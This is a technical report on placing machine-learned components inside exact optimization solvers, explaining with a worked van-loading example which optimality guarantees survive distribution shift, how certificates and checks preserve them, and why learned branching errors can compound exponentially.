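# Learned Components Inside Optimization Solvers: Failure Under Distribution Shift, Surviving Guarantees and Oversight

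## How an exact solver works and where learned components are placed

Optimization solvers are programs that search a very large set of possible plans for the best one. Companies use them to route delivery vans, roster crews, schedule machines and choose which power plants to run. An exact solver returns a solution and a proof of how far that solution can be from the best one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have placed machine-learned components inside and around exact solvers, mostly to make the solvers faster, and some commercial solvers now include them.

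A parcel company might use planning software that produces routes every morning and reports the status "optimal". If all of the software follows fixed rules, "optimal" means that no other set of routes for that morning's problem is cheaper by more than a small tolerance. If one part of the software is a model trained on last year's deliveries, and the company has since moved its depot, whether "optimal" still means this depends on where the model sits in the software. The solver's proof of optimality still holds if the model only changed the order of the search. But if the model deleted the best route before the solver started, the proof covers only the smaller problem that remained.

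### A van, three parcels and a proof

A mixed-integer program is the problem of choosing x to minimize a linear objective cᵀx subject to linear constraints Ax ≥ b, where some entries of x must be whole numbers. This requirement lets a model express yes-or-no decisions. For example, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can represent whether a van drives from one address to another, or whether a job runs on machine 3.

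For example, suppose a van can carry 10 units of weight. Parcel A weighs 6 and is worth 20, parcel B weighs 5 and is worth 16, and parcel C weighs 5 and is worth 15. If each letter is 1 when its parcel is loaded and 0 otherwise, the problem is to maximize 20A + 16B + 15C subject to 6A + 5B + 5C ≤ 10. An obvious rule of thumb is to start with the parcel that has the most value per unit of weight. That loads A, which leaves no room for B or C, for a total value of 20. The best load is B and C, worth 31, which can be confirmed by listing all eight combinations. Sixty parcels have more than a quintillion combinations, so a solver needs some other way to be sure it has found the best load.

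The solver starts from the relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement, so the van may carry part of a parcel. This problem is easy to solve, and the answer is all of A plus 0.8 of B, worth 20 + 12.8 = 32.8. Every real load is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so 32.8 is an optimistic bound that no real load can exceed.

Branch and bound closes the gap between that bound and a real plan. *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from Gurobi, the maker of a leading commercial solver, explains that the solver picks a variable whose relaxed value is fractional and creates two subproblems that both exclude that value. It solves the relaxation of each and repeats. It keeps the best feasible solution so far, called the incumbent, and discards any subproblem whose bound cannot beat it. For the van, the whole tree has seven entries.

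| Subproblem | Best relaxed load | Bound | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | A and 0.8 of B | 32.8 | B is fractional, so split on B |
| B in | B and 5/6 of A | 32.67 | A is fractional, so split on A |
| B in, A out | B and C | 31 | Whole parcels: first incumbent, worth 31 |
| B in, A in | none (weight 11) | none | Impossible, discard |
| B out | A and 0.8 of C | 32 | Could still beat 31, so split on C |
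| B out, C in | C and 5/6 of A | 31.67 | Real loads have whole-number values, so 31 at most: discard |
| B out, C out | A | 20 | Worse than 31, discard |

The incumbent is optimal because every possible load falls either under one of the discarded entries, where nothing can beat 31, or under "B in, A out", where the bound rules out any load worth more than the incumbent.

The optimality gap, the difference between the incumbent and the best remaining bound, measures the solver's progress at any point in the search. When the solver has found B and C but has not yet split the "B out" subproblem, the incumbent is 31 and the best remaining bound is 32. Scavuzzo, Aardal and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning augmented branch and bound for mixed integer linear programming*, a survey of the field, divide the difference by the larger of the two values, which gives 1/32, or about 3.1%. In problems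 that minimize cost, as most routing problems do, the bound lies below the incumbent. The solver is done when the two values are equal.

Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but keep every whole-number solution, so the solver can prove the optimum with less splitting. A and B together weigh 11, so no valid load contains both, and the solver can add A + B ≤ 1. The relaxed optimum falls from 32.8 to 32 (A and 0.8 of C). A and C also weigh 11, so the solver can add A + C ≤ 1, and the relaxed optimum becomes B and C, worth 31. This is a whole-number solution, so the two cuts prove it optimal without any splitting. Solvers do not add every such constraint at the start because there are usually an enormous number of them and each one makes the relaxation slower to solve.

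At the root of the van problem only B was fractional, so the solver had no choice about where to split. In a large routing problem many variables are fractional at once, and the choice among them greatly affects solving time. *Two-Stage Learning to Branch in Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithms*, by You, Yang and colleagues, reports that picking the split at random made an exact vehicle-routing solver more than eight times slower than a good hand-written rule. The most reliable rule is strong branching, which tests each candidate split before choosing one. To test B in the van problem, the solver solves the relaxations for "B in" and "B out" and finds that the bound drops by 0.13 in one and by 0.8 in the other. A common method is to multiply the two drops and pick the candidate with the highest product. Strong branching produces small trees, but it requires solving two linear programs per candidate.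 Solvers therefore use it near the top of the tree and then switch to pseudocosts, which are running averages of how much earlier splits on the same variable moved the bound.

When the search ends, the solver reports a status. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines OPTIMAL as solved to optimality "subject to tolerances". A sample run in Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explores 313,128 subproblems in 4.8 seconds and ends with the line "Optimal solution found (tolerance 1.00e-04)". That tolerance allows a gap of 0.01%, or about 4 on a plan that costs 40,000. An older edition of *Optimization Status Codes* lists other codes for runs that stopped because time ran out, or because the solver had a solution but could not meet its tolerances. These codes describe the search, but not where the problem's numbers came from or whether another program removed options before the search began.

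### Six places for a learned component

The case for learning in a solver rests on two observations that Andrea Lodi takes from earlier work in the Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA 107* (2025). For some solver decisions, people know a good rule that is too slow, and a model can imitate it much faster. Strong branching is the standard example. For other decisions, nobody has a good theory, and a model can try options and learn from the results. Scale is another reason to use learning. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (Kimiaei, Kungurtsev and Olimba, 2025) cites the task of assigning millions of virtual machines to hundreds of thousands of servers at Amazon as far beyond exact solvers, so practitioners settle for near-optimal methods. Companies also tend to solve nearly the same problem repeatedly, so past solutions are informative about new ones.

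In this report, a "learned component" is any part of the pipeline that was fitted to data or written by a trained model. It can steer the search, propose solutions, reduce the problem, decide when to stop, supply costs or constraints, or write the optimization model or the solver's code.

Steering the search is the most studied of these. The learned component chooses which variable to split on, which cuts to add, or which settings to use. You and colleagues, for example, use learning to choose splits in a routing solver that gives each possible route its own variable. There are far too many routes to list, so the solver starts with a few and repeatedly solves a "pricing" problem to look for another that could lower the cost, a method called column generation. Strong branching, which tests candidate splits before choosing one, is slow here because each test means generating routes again. You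 and colleagues train one model to rank the candidates using features of the road graph that are quick to compute. Another model uses the results of a quick linear-programming test to predict how far each split will move the bound, and only the candidates that still look promising get the full test. Solving time fell by about 45% on routing with vehicle capacities and about 50% on routing with delivery time windows. The published version of *Two-Stage Learning to Branch in Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithms* carries a note that reviewers replicated the results. The tree still covers every plan whatever the models choose, so a bad choice makes the search slower.

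Cuts have proved harder to learn than branching. Lodi attributes this to the lack of anything like strong branching for cuts, which leaves a model with no expert to imitate. As of January 2025, Lodi considered the work to be at the demonstration stage. Solver settings are easier to learn because an engineer can run each training problem with an option on and off, record which was faster, and train an ordinary classifier on the results.

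A learned component can also propose full or partial solutions, usually called warm starts, which the solver can accept or ignore. *Differentiable Initialization-Accelerated CPU-GPU Hybrid Combinatorial Scheduling* (2026) uses a fast approximate scheduler to produce start values for Gurobi and other solvers. It describes these values as non-binding hints that leave the solver free to explore the whole solution space. Liu and Yang (2026) do something similar with routes in *Imperfect Is Perfect*. Their network scores road links, and a generator uses the scores to build a pool of ordinary routes in seconds. At each round of column generation, the solver checks the pool before searching for routes itself, and it admits a pooled route only if that route passes the same test as the routes it finds itself. An exact search at the end confirms that no useful route is missing.

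On 95 instances with 300 to 1,000 customers, this pool alone cut the root relaxation time to 26.1% of the solver's usual time. Adding a learned starting point for the solver's internal prices and a graphics processor for the exact search cut it to 13.2%, with the same certified bound every time. The same method without the graphics processor certified all 25 instances of a machine-scheduling benchmark, while the original solver certified 20. Surprisingly, a varied pool of mediocre routes helped more than the routes that make up the optimal relaxed solution. When given those routes, the solver performed badly and failed to finish on half of the hardest instances.

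Proposals often speed up the search less than hoped. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) compares two uses of the same learned policy for deciding which power plants run and when. As a warm start, the policy made the solver only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster, because the solver spends most of its time tightening the bound and a better incumbent does little to help with that. Using the policy to fix variables before the solve made the solver several times faster, with slightly worse solutions.

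Fixing variables this way is a form of problem reduction, in which the pipeline gives the solver a smaller problem by fixing variables or deleting options. Ordinary solvers also reduce problems, in a step called presolve, but they do it by logical deduction. Gurobi gives the example of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 15 with upper limits of 7, 3 and 5. Only one assignment satisfies it, so the solver can safely substitute the values and drop the constraints. A learned reduction removes what past data suggest will not matter, without proving it, so a wrong guess may remove the best plan before the search starts.

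Morabit, Desaulniers and Lodi (2022), in *Learning to repeatedly solve routing problems*, give the example of a delivery company that serves the same customers every day with changed demands. A neural network estimates whether each link in yesterday's routes will survive in today's solution, using inputs such as the coordinates of the link's two ends, their distance from the depot, and their old and new demands. The method then forces the likely survivors into the new plan and merges each chain of forced links into a single link. In their illustration, if the network picked out exactly the links that the old and new solutions share, a problem with 110 nodes would shrink to 54. If a forced chain of customers would overload a vehicle, the method releases the least certain links one at a time until the chain fits. This keeps the plan feasible, but no similar step limits its cost. The networks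 were right about 70% to 88% of links, and the resulting plans were between 0% and 1.7% worse than the reference solutions.

Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the optimality gap. According to the literature review in *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026), a paper on assigning trains to station platforms, a model can have strong prediction scores and still leave a large gap when a link that the best solution needs falls just outside the retained set. One missing link out of thousands barely changes an average score. Other reductions work on the variables directly. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (2026) uses a neural network to score every pairing of a traffic flow with a road segment, then builds the optimization problem only from the pairings that rank well. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) applies a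 large language model to industrial scheduling and predicts which variables the solver can fix to zero. The paper calls the smaller problem equivalent to the original, which is true only if every prediction is right.

The term "warm start" can leave unclear which of these a product does. Scavuzzo and colleagues use it for methods that fix some variables to their predicted values and let the solver optimize the rest. In the scheduling work above, it means a hint that fixes no variables. An engineer who reads "we warm-start the solver with a neural network" in a vendor's documentation cannot tell from that sentence whether the solver considered every plan.

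A learned component can also decide when to stop, without changing the problem or how the solver searches. Solvers often find the best plan early and spend most of their time proving that it is optimal. In an electricity-network example from *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026), the solver found the optimal solution after 57 seconds and finished the proof after nearly 120. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to estimate the true distance between the incumbent and the unknown optimum from the bounds, the elapsed time and the number of explored subproblems. The solver stops when the estimate drops below a threshold.

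To set the threshold, the method takes 100 further problems with known answers and chooses the loosest value at which at least 96 of them, the number its formula requires, would have stopped with a solution within 0.1% of the best. This cut solving time by 66% compared with Gurobi on freight network design, and by more than 60% on five of the six problem families. In exchange, the solver no longer proves that each solution is good enough, but a new problem from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of ending within 0.1% of the best.

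A learned component may also supply the costs or constraints, leaving the solver unchanged. Predicted travel times between stops are a common example, and a fitted formula for how long a batch spends in a furnace could serve as a constraint in a machine schedule. In the same issue of the Mathematical Optimization Society newsletter, Axel Parmentier describes a neural network that turns each problem into a list of coefficients, for which an optimizer then finds the best feasible plan. The network is trained on the quality of the resulting plans. A method of this kind won a vehicle-routing competition held with the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The optimizer's answer is exact for the coefficients it receives, even if they differ from the real costs.

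Finally, a trained model can write the optimization model or the solver's code. A dispatcher might type that no driver may start before six in the morning, and a language model would add the constraint to the model file. If it writes the constraint incorrectly, the solver's proof will be correct but apply to the wrong problem. Language models have also begun to write the rules inside solvers. *SHSP* (2026), a paper on predicting solutions to mixed-integer programs, cites work by Hou and colleagues from the same year that used language models to discover branching policies automatically. People can read such a rule line by line, which they can't usefully do with a neural network's weights, but the rule may still be bad.

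### When the problems change

Distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model is used on and those it was trained on. Most of its causes are ordinary. A company opens a new depot, and every distance-to-depot figure in a routing model's input changes although the customers have not moved. Customers who used to accept parcels all morning now get one-hour windows, so two neighbouring addresses that always shared a route no longer can. In December a problem has 400 stops, while those in the training data had 100. Even a new server may cause a shift. The stopping rule of Clarke and Stellato takes elapsed seconds as an input, so a faster machine would give the network combinations of time and progress that were absent from its training data.

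Morabit and colleagues trained their networks on narrow data. They trained 72 separate networks, one for each combination of eight customer maps and nine patterns of demand change, and tested each network on five new problems generated the same way. That design makes sense for a company whose map never changes, but the good results are little evidence of how the networks would perform on a day when a tenth of the customers are new.

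Plenty of shifts do no harm. You and colleagues report that their branching models carry over well to routing problems of other sizes. Lodi says the same of an influential graph neural network (a network that treats the variables and constraints of a problem as linked points) that Gasse and colleagues trained to imitate strong branching: taught on set covering, the task of choosing the cheapest collection of sets that covers everything, it handles larger set-covering problems nicely. The same network does poorly on facility location, which asks where to open warehouses. This is misgeneralization: behaviour that was good on the training problems and is bad on shifted ones. (Goal misgeneralization is narrower, and means that a system stays competent under shift but pursues a different aim from the one intended.)

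An overfitted model does distinctly worse on held-out test problems than on its training problems, so developers normally catch overfitting during testing. Misgeneralization can escape the same tests because the test problems normally come from the same source as the training problems, with the same depot and time windows. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail when the depot moves.

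## Which guarantees survive when the learned component is wrong

The damage from a misgeneralizing model depends on how the solver uses its output. An exact solver guarantees that a finished plan satisfies every constraint and that no other plan is better by more than the reported gap. Some learned components cannot affect either guarantee, however wrong they are. With others, both guarantees still hold, but for a different problem from the one the company has.

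### Steering the search

A learned branching rule cannot exclude a valid integer solution, even if it makes the worst possible choice every time. If it picks an integer variable whose relaxed value is 3.4, the solver creates one subproblem where the variable is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4. No whole number lies between 3 and 4, so every integer solution falls into one of the two. The same argument works for any fractional variable the model picks. Bad picks do make the bounds move slowly, so the solver discards few subproblems and the tree grows. Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, prove that the tree can become exponentially larger even when a learned rule's scores are almost identical to those of strong branching.

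A cut is valid if every feasible whole-number solution satisfies it. In the usual design, the solver's own routines derive a pool of valid cuts and the model only ranks them, so a poor ranking can leave the relaxation loose or slow to solve but cannot make a cut invalid. This guarantee is lost if the model generates cuts itself or reuses cuts from earlier problems. In the van problem, the cut A + B ≤ 1 is valid at capacity 10, but at capacity 11 it removes the best load.

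Learned solver settings mostly follow the same pattern. *Machine Learning in MIP Solvers* (Berthold, 2024) describes several either-or choices that models make inside the commercial solver FICO Xpress and the open-source solver SCIP. A wrong choice usually means a longer solve, and how much longer depends on how differently the two options perform.

Scaling is a partial exception, because a model that picks the wrong scaling can make the answer somewhat less accurate as well as slow the solver. Scaling multiplies the rows and columns of a problem by constants so that the numbers have similar sizes. The scaled problem is mathematically equivalent to the original, but the choice of constants affects how far rounding errors spread. The condition number measures how strongly a small change in the data can alter the answer. In Berthold's small example, one standard scaling method leaves it at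 about 245, while another reduces it to 25. More than half of the client problems that Berthold's company saw in 2019 had some numerical issue.

These arguments also hold only if the learned rule can only choose from a list that the solver offers. In practice such a rule often runs as a plugin, which may be able to do more, such as add constraints. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a mode of SCIP that runs only plugins marked as safe for it. The plugin's developer sets this mark, and SCIP cannot check that it is correct.

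"Only time is lost" is a weaker guarantee when the solver has a time limit. A dispatcher who needs routes by six in the morning has to stop the solver at some point, and a slow search can then end with a worse plan. The reported gap is still a valid upper limit on the error, so a worse plan produces a larger gap. If the solver had loaded only parcel A when time ran out, with the bound still at 32.8, it would report a gap of 12.8/32.8, or 39%, while the true shortfall against the best load is 11/31, or 35%. If it had found B and C by then, with the same bound, it would report a gap of 5.5% even though the load was already optimal.

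### Proposing solutions

A model trained on vans of capacity 11 might propose loading A and B into a van of capacity 10. The solver adds up the weights, gets 11 and rejects the proposal. If the model proposes A alone, which is a poor but feasible load, the solver accepts it as an incumbent worth 20. The solver then discards only subproblems that cannot beat 20. Any subproblem that contains the load of B and C has a bound of at least 31, so it stays in the search.

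The guarantee depends entirely on the check. If the solver accepted the claimed value of 36 without adding up the weights, every subproblem would look worse than the incumbent, since the bound for the whole problem is 32.8. The solver would stop at once and report an impossible load as optimal. Hojny and colleagues note that hand-written heuristics likewise cannot cause wrong results as long as the solver checks their solutions correctly. They add that some of SCIP's heuristics also derive reductions, such as a constraint that rules out a combination of values, and SCIP's exact mode switches those off.

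Many learned proposals come from large neighbourhood search, which Lodi describes in the Mathematical Optimization Society newsletter as fixing some of the variables and optimizing the rest as a smaller problem. When a solver runs this as one of its heuristics, it treats the result as a proposal and still searches the full problem, so it wastes a little time if the network fixes the wrong variables. If the pipeline solves only the smaller problem, the same mistake can exclude the best plan.

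### Deleting options before the solve

In *Improving Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming Problems based on Problem Reduction* (2022), a neural network estimates the probability that each binary variable equals 1. The method takes a preset share of the variables, those with probabilities closest to 0 or 1, fixes them to their predicted values, and gives the remaining problem to the solver. According to *Generalization of Machine Learning for Problem Reduction* (2020), a study of the travelling salesman problem, learned reductions can usually remove many variables but do not guarantee optimality.

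The van example shows what can go wrong without the guarantee. Suppose the company's van has always had a capacity of 11. The best load is then A and B, worth 36, compared with 35 for A and C and 31 for B and C. Because A is in every best load, a filter trained on past loads learns the rule "always load A". The rule passes every test on problems from the same van.

One day the company sends a smaller van with a capacity of 10. The filter fixes A = 1 and passes the solver this problem: maximize 20 + 16B + 15C subject to 5B + 5C ≤ 4. Neither B nor C fits into the remaining 4 units. The solver returns A alone, worth 20, with a bound of 20, a gap of zero and the status OPTIMAL. The best load, B and C, is worth 31.

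The solver correctly found a load that fits and is worth 20, the most that any load containing A can be worth. But a reader of the output will take 20 as the maximum for any load that morning, when some load without A is worth more. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves the general result that deleting options can leave the optimum unchanged or make it worse, but never improve it. After an unchecked reduction, the incumbent is therefore still a feasible plan with a correct objective value, but the bound may be false for the full problem.

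Bigger mistakes are sometimes easier to notice. If the filter had fixed both A and B, the solver would have reported the reduced problem as infeasible, and someone would have asked why. When the filter leaves a mediocre but feasible plan, the solver gives no such signal.

A partial remedy is to solve the relaxation of the full problem once and compare the plan with that bound. Here the plan's value is 20 and the bound is 32.8, so the plan could be up to 39% below the optimum, which ought to worry a planner. But even the best load, 31, is 5.5% below the bound, so a modest gap does not show that the filter did any harm.

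### Making a reduction safe

One way to make a reduction safe is to restore the deleted options before claiming a proof. Morabit, Desaulniers and Lodi (2022) do this for bus and driver scheduling and for delivery routing with time windows in *Machine-learning-based arc selection for constrained shortest path problems in column generation*. Their column generation solver spends most of its time searching a network for useful new routes. In their problems, at most 18% of the network's links ever appeared in a route that the search generated. They trained a classifier to keep the promising links and ran the search on the smaller network. When that search finds no more useful routes, the solver returns to the complete network.

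Solving time fell by up to 40%. If the classifier is wrong, the solver has to search the complete network more often, but it always searches that network before concluding that no useful route remains. By contrast, the same three researchers' method for daily routing, described earlier, forces predicted links into the plan and never reconsiders them.

In the van example, restoring the options would mean solving the problem with A loaded, which gives 20, and then checking the loads without A. Their bound is 31, which beats 20, so the solver would continue and find B and C. This is the same as splitting on A and exploring the "A in" side first, so the filter would affect only the order of the search.

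The other way is to check each deletion against the bound. To test the claim "every best load contains A", the solver computes the optimistic bound with A left out and compares it with the value of the best load it has found. At capacity 11, the bound without A is 31 and the solver has a load worth 36, so every best load contains A and fixing A is safe. At capacity 10, the bound without A is again 31, but no load is worth more than 31, so the test fails and A stays undecided.

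Solvers have long used a version that takes less computation, called reduced-cost fixing. Solving the relaxation once gives each variable a reduced cost, which limits how good the bound could be if that variable changed value. If the change would push the bound below the incumbent, the solver can permanently fix the variable at its current value.

Li and Hai build these tests into a general design in which a model proposes either deletions or an incumbent strong enough to justify them, and the solver acts only on proposals that a test confirms. When they applied their trained predictors to shifted problems, plans made without the test lost up to 26% of the optimal value, while plans made from the same predictions with the test lost none.

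A test confirms only what it can prove, so some correct predictions go unused. On 35 knapsack problems of the same form as the van example, the test never removed a best load. On one type of problem, it left only 14% of the items for the solver to decide. On two other types, including one where an item's value closely follows its weight, it fixed nothing. The same happens with the van at capacity 10. Even when the load of B and C is already known, the bound with A forced in is 32.8, so the test cannot rule out A.

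Two deletions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If two routes are equally good, either can be deleted because the other remains, but deleting both may remove every optimal plan. Li and Hai therefore make such deletions one at a time and repeat the test on the remaining problem.

The strength of a check also depends on what it certifies. On a railway benchmark with 63,009 columns, Li and Hai used a weaker test that only limits how much worse the plan can get. It removed 99.5% of the columns and cut the solving time from 530 seconds to under 8, plus 11 seconds for the relaxation. The plan was only 1.15% worse than the best, but the test guaranteed only that it would cost no more than about 7,800 times the optimum, which is too loose to be useful. Li and Hai also report that their first timings on smaller benchmarks, with average speed-ups of 32 and 78 times, did not hold up,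 because SCIP solved those problems in seconds on its own with its standard presolve switched on.

### Deciding when to stop

The learned stopping rule of Clarke and Stellato ends the search when a neural network's estimate of the distance to the optimum drops below a threshold. The network's inputs describe the solver's progress, not the problem. Its estimate can never exceed the difference between the solver's upper and lower bounds, so it shrinks to zero as the solver finishes proving optimality. Only an underestimate of the distance can lead to a worse solution, since an overestimate just makes the solver run longer.

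The 95% guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to bound the chance of error on the next case. Each of the 100 solved problems used for calibration has a loosest threshold that would still have produced a good enough plan, and the method uses the fifth smallest of these. If a new problem comes from the same source, its own loosest threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 when ranked with the other 100. The chance that it falls below the fifth smallest is then 5 in 101, so the stop is good with probability 96/101, just over 95%. This holds even if the network is inaccurate; a bad network only leads to a threshold that saves less time.

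Clarke and Stellato report that the rule stopped Gurobi 95% sooner on maximum independent set problems, 88% sooner on vertex cover and 78% sooner on switching lines in an electricity network. On a sixth family, generalized independent set, it stopped Gurobi only 8% sooner. They ran the solvers on a single thread with presolve disabled, so the time savings could be smaller against a normally configured solver.

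The results also missed the 95% target fairly often without any deliberate shift. Clarke and Stellato tested the rule on six problem families with two commercial solvers, Gurobi and COPT. In five of the twelve combinations, fewer than 95% of the test problems ended within 0.1% of the optimum, and the lowest rates were 78.6% and 80%. This is partly because the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 100 problems, another theorem in the same work guarantees, with 95% confidence, a success rate of only about 81%. The misses were mild, though, with an average distance from the optimum of at most 0.17% in every combination.

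Distribution shift removes the basis for the guarantee. If the depot has moved, the new problem is no longer interchangeable with the 100 calibration problems, and its number can fall anywhere in the ranking. On the old problems, a solver that found a plan in the first minute and then failed to improve it had usually found the best plan and was proving that it was the best. After the shift, the same pattern could mean that the solver is stuck on a poor plan. The network cannot distinguish the two cases because the data that changed are not among its inputs. Clarke and Stellato list shift as a limitation but did not test it.

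When the learned rule stops the solver, the solver's own gap is still correct, as it is when a time limit stops it. That gap may be 4% when the network's estimate is below 0.1%. The estimate is only a prediction, so the planner sees the guarantee only if the software also shows the solver's gap.

### Supplying the numbers or writing the model

If a model predicts that parcel A weighs 5 when it weighs 6, the solver will load A and B into a van of capacity 10 and prove that 36 is the best possible value. The van will be overloaded by one unit. A wrong cost leads to a plan that is optimal for the wrong prices, and a wrong constraint can produce a plan that nobody can carry out. The solver takes its numbers as given, so its output reveals neither error.

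The same applies when a language model writes the constraints, but a partial check exists for this case. Language models increasingly rewrite existing optimization models to make them easier to solve, and a missing constraint can look like a success because the solver finishes sooner. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares the original model with the rewritten one. It accepts the pair only with a proof that any feasible plan for either model can be turned into a feasible plan for the other that is at least as good. The two optimal values must then be equal, but the rewrite can still drop plans that could never be best.

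This criterion gives the right answer for the van on both days. At capacity 11, every load can be converted into A and B, a load that is in the reduced problem and at least as good. At capacity 10, the load of B and C is worth 31 and no load in the reduced problem is worth as much, so no valid proof exists.

Bai and colleagues tested the checker on AI-written reformulations of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, MIPLIB 2017, some with over a million variables. It certified every one, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 deliberately faulty proofs. The checking time excludes preparing the proofs, and Bai and colleagues have not yet automated the whole process. They also state that the checker compares two numerical models and cannot establish whether the original model matches the request in words. If a language model turned "no driver may start before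 six" into a limit on finishing times, the checker could still certify every later reformulation as equivalent to that faulty model.

### Rounding errors and certificates

Solvers can also be wrong without a learned component, because they calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations, up to limits called tolerances. Suppose a model uses the constraint "parcels on van 7 ≤ 1,000,000 × (van 7 is rented)", and the solver treats 0.00001 as zero. It can then set the rental variable to 0.00001, count the van as not rented, and still put 10 parcels on it. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026), which uses Gurobi runs in place of hand-written proofs, names these tolerances as a gap in its argument.

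Such errors are rare, but they do occur. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tested a method that repeatedly calls a solver on yes-or-no problems, using 1,786 benchmark instances. Proofs written by a second solver showed that Gurobi had wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four instances. A version of SCIP that uses exact arithmetic also gave four wrong results.

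Exact arithmetic alone doesn't prevent programming errors. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) therefore proposed that solvers write a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. SCIP 10 now writes such certificates, as Hojny and colleagues describe. The certificate states the problem in exact numbers, gives the solution and the claimed bounds, and then derives the bound step by step, using only a few kinds of argument.

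For the van at capacity 10, a complete proof needs three steps:

1. Add one-sixth of the weight limit, 6A + 5B + 5C ≤ 10, to one-sixth of B ≤ 1, and drop C, which cannot be negative. This gives A + B ≤ 11/6. The left side is a whole number, so A + B ≤ 1.
2. Do the same with C in place of B, which gives A + C ≤ 1.
3. Add 16 times the first result to 15 times the second, which gives 31A + 16B + 15C ≤ 31. Since A cannot be negative, 20A + 16B + 15C ≤ 31.

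The value of the load is 20A + 16B + 15C, so no load is worth more than 31. A checker only has to confirm the sums and the rounding, without knowing how the solver found them. This makes certificates a good defence against errors in solver code that a language model wrote. If a machine-written rule discards a subproblem it should have kept, the derivation will be missing a step and the checker will reject it.

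Certification still makes solving much slower. On MIPLIB 2017 problems with a two-hour limit, SCIP's exact mode solved 161 to optimality, while the ordinary version solved 342 and was about ten times faster. Much of the difference comes from features that the exact mode doesn't have yet. The exact mode was about three times slower than ordinary SCIP without those features.

In the hitting-set experiments, writing the proofs added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking them took a median of almost six times as long as solving. The checker finished 712 of the 741 proofs within ten hours each. A company that plans routes every morning could log proofs daily and check a sample later, but could not check them all before the vans leave.

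Even a perfect certificate covers only the problem written at its top. If the learned filter has already fixed A = 1, the certificate begins with a problem in which A = 1. The proof is then that 5B + 5C ≤ 4 means B + C ≤ 0.8, so B + C = 0 and no load is worth more than 20. Every step is correct, and the checker will accept it. SCIP's certificates have a similar limit with ordinary presolve. They cover the problem after presolve, along with a check that the final solution is feasible for the original, and separate methods for certifying the presolve steps exist only for some problem types. Checking whether the right problem went into the solver requires comparing the problem in the certificate with the company's own records of its parcels, vans and rules.

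### The placements compared

| Placement of the learned component | What survives a wrong output | What is lost | Does the solver's output show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the search | A feasible plan and a valid proof for the full problem | Time, or plan quality if there is a time limit | Yes, as a longer run or a larger gap |
| Proposing solutions | The same, if the solver checks each proposal | Usually a little time | Yes, as a longer run |
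| Reducing the problem, unchecked | A feasible plan with the right cost | The proof for the full problem, and possibly the best plan | No, the gap can be zero, unless the reduced problem has no solution |
| Reducing the problem, with deleted options restored or each deletion tested | A feasible plan and a valid proof for the full problem | Some of the speed-up | Yes, as a longer run |
| Deciding when to stop | A feasible plan and the solver's own gap at that moment | Plan quality, and under shift the 95% guarantee | Yes, if the software displays the solver's own gap |
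| Supplying costs or constraints | A proof that is valid for the supplied numbers | Optimality at real costs, or feasibility if a constraint is wrong | No |
| Writing the optimization model | A proof that is valid for the model as written | The link to the problem that people meant | No |
| Writing the solver's code | Whatever an independent checker confirms | Possibly feasibility and the proof | Only if the solver writes a certificate and someone checks it |

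## Worst-case bounds on speed and schedule quality

The exponential slowdown that Cheng and Basu proved for learned branching rules arises in artificial problems that are simple enough to follow by hand.

### How small errors multiply

The problem consists of n separate blocks, each with five binary variables: b, p, y₁, y₂ and y₃. A block earns 24b + Mp + 4y₁ + 8y₂ + 8y₃, where M = 7n + 8, and the solver maximizes the total. Choosing b rules out p, because 2b + p ≤ 2. The sum of b and any two of the y variables must also be at most 2. The best whole-number solution sets b to 0 and the other variables to 1, which earns M + 20 per block. The best solution to the relaxation sets b to ½, p to 1 and each y to ¾, which earns M + 27 per block. The solver therefore has to lower its bound by 7 per block to prove a plan optimal.

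With 20 blocks, M is 148 and the bound starts 140 above the best plan. Suppose the solver splits on b in one block. On the side without b, the bound falls by 7, which settles the block. On the side with b, the bound falls by 141, to below the value of the best plan, so the solver doesn't have to explore that side. Twenty such splits finish the proof, with a tree of 41 subproblems.

If the solver splits on y₁ instead, the bound falls by only 3 on each side and the block stays unsettled. After the solver has split on y₁ in every block, the bound has fallen by only 60 of the required 140, so the solver still cannot discard any subproblems. The tree already has 2,097,151 subproblems by then, and the search must continue. For n blocks, the good tree has 2n + 1 subproblems and the bad one has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

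A bad split leaves the same unfinished work on both sides, so it doubles what remains, and each further bad split doubles it again. Errors in a branching rule therefore compound, whereas errors in demand forecasts often partly cancel when a planner adds up many forecasts.

The argument so far is only against choosing y₁, which strong branching would not do. Strong branching multiplies the two drops in the bound and gets 7 × 141 = 987 for b and 3 × 3 = 9 for y₁, so a slightly inaccurate imitation would also choose b. Cheng and Basu's theorem about small errors relies on a detail of the scoring formula. Solvers replace any drop below a small floor, often one millionth, with the floor, so that a drop of zero does not make the whole product zero. Cheng and Basu multiply the objective by a constant so small that every drop lies below the floor. Every candidate then gets the same score, and strong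 branching breaks the tie by taking the first variable in the list, which is b. A learned rule with the same scores plus an arbitrarily small bonus for y₁ picks y₁ every time, and the tree grows from 2n + 1 subproblems to at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

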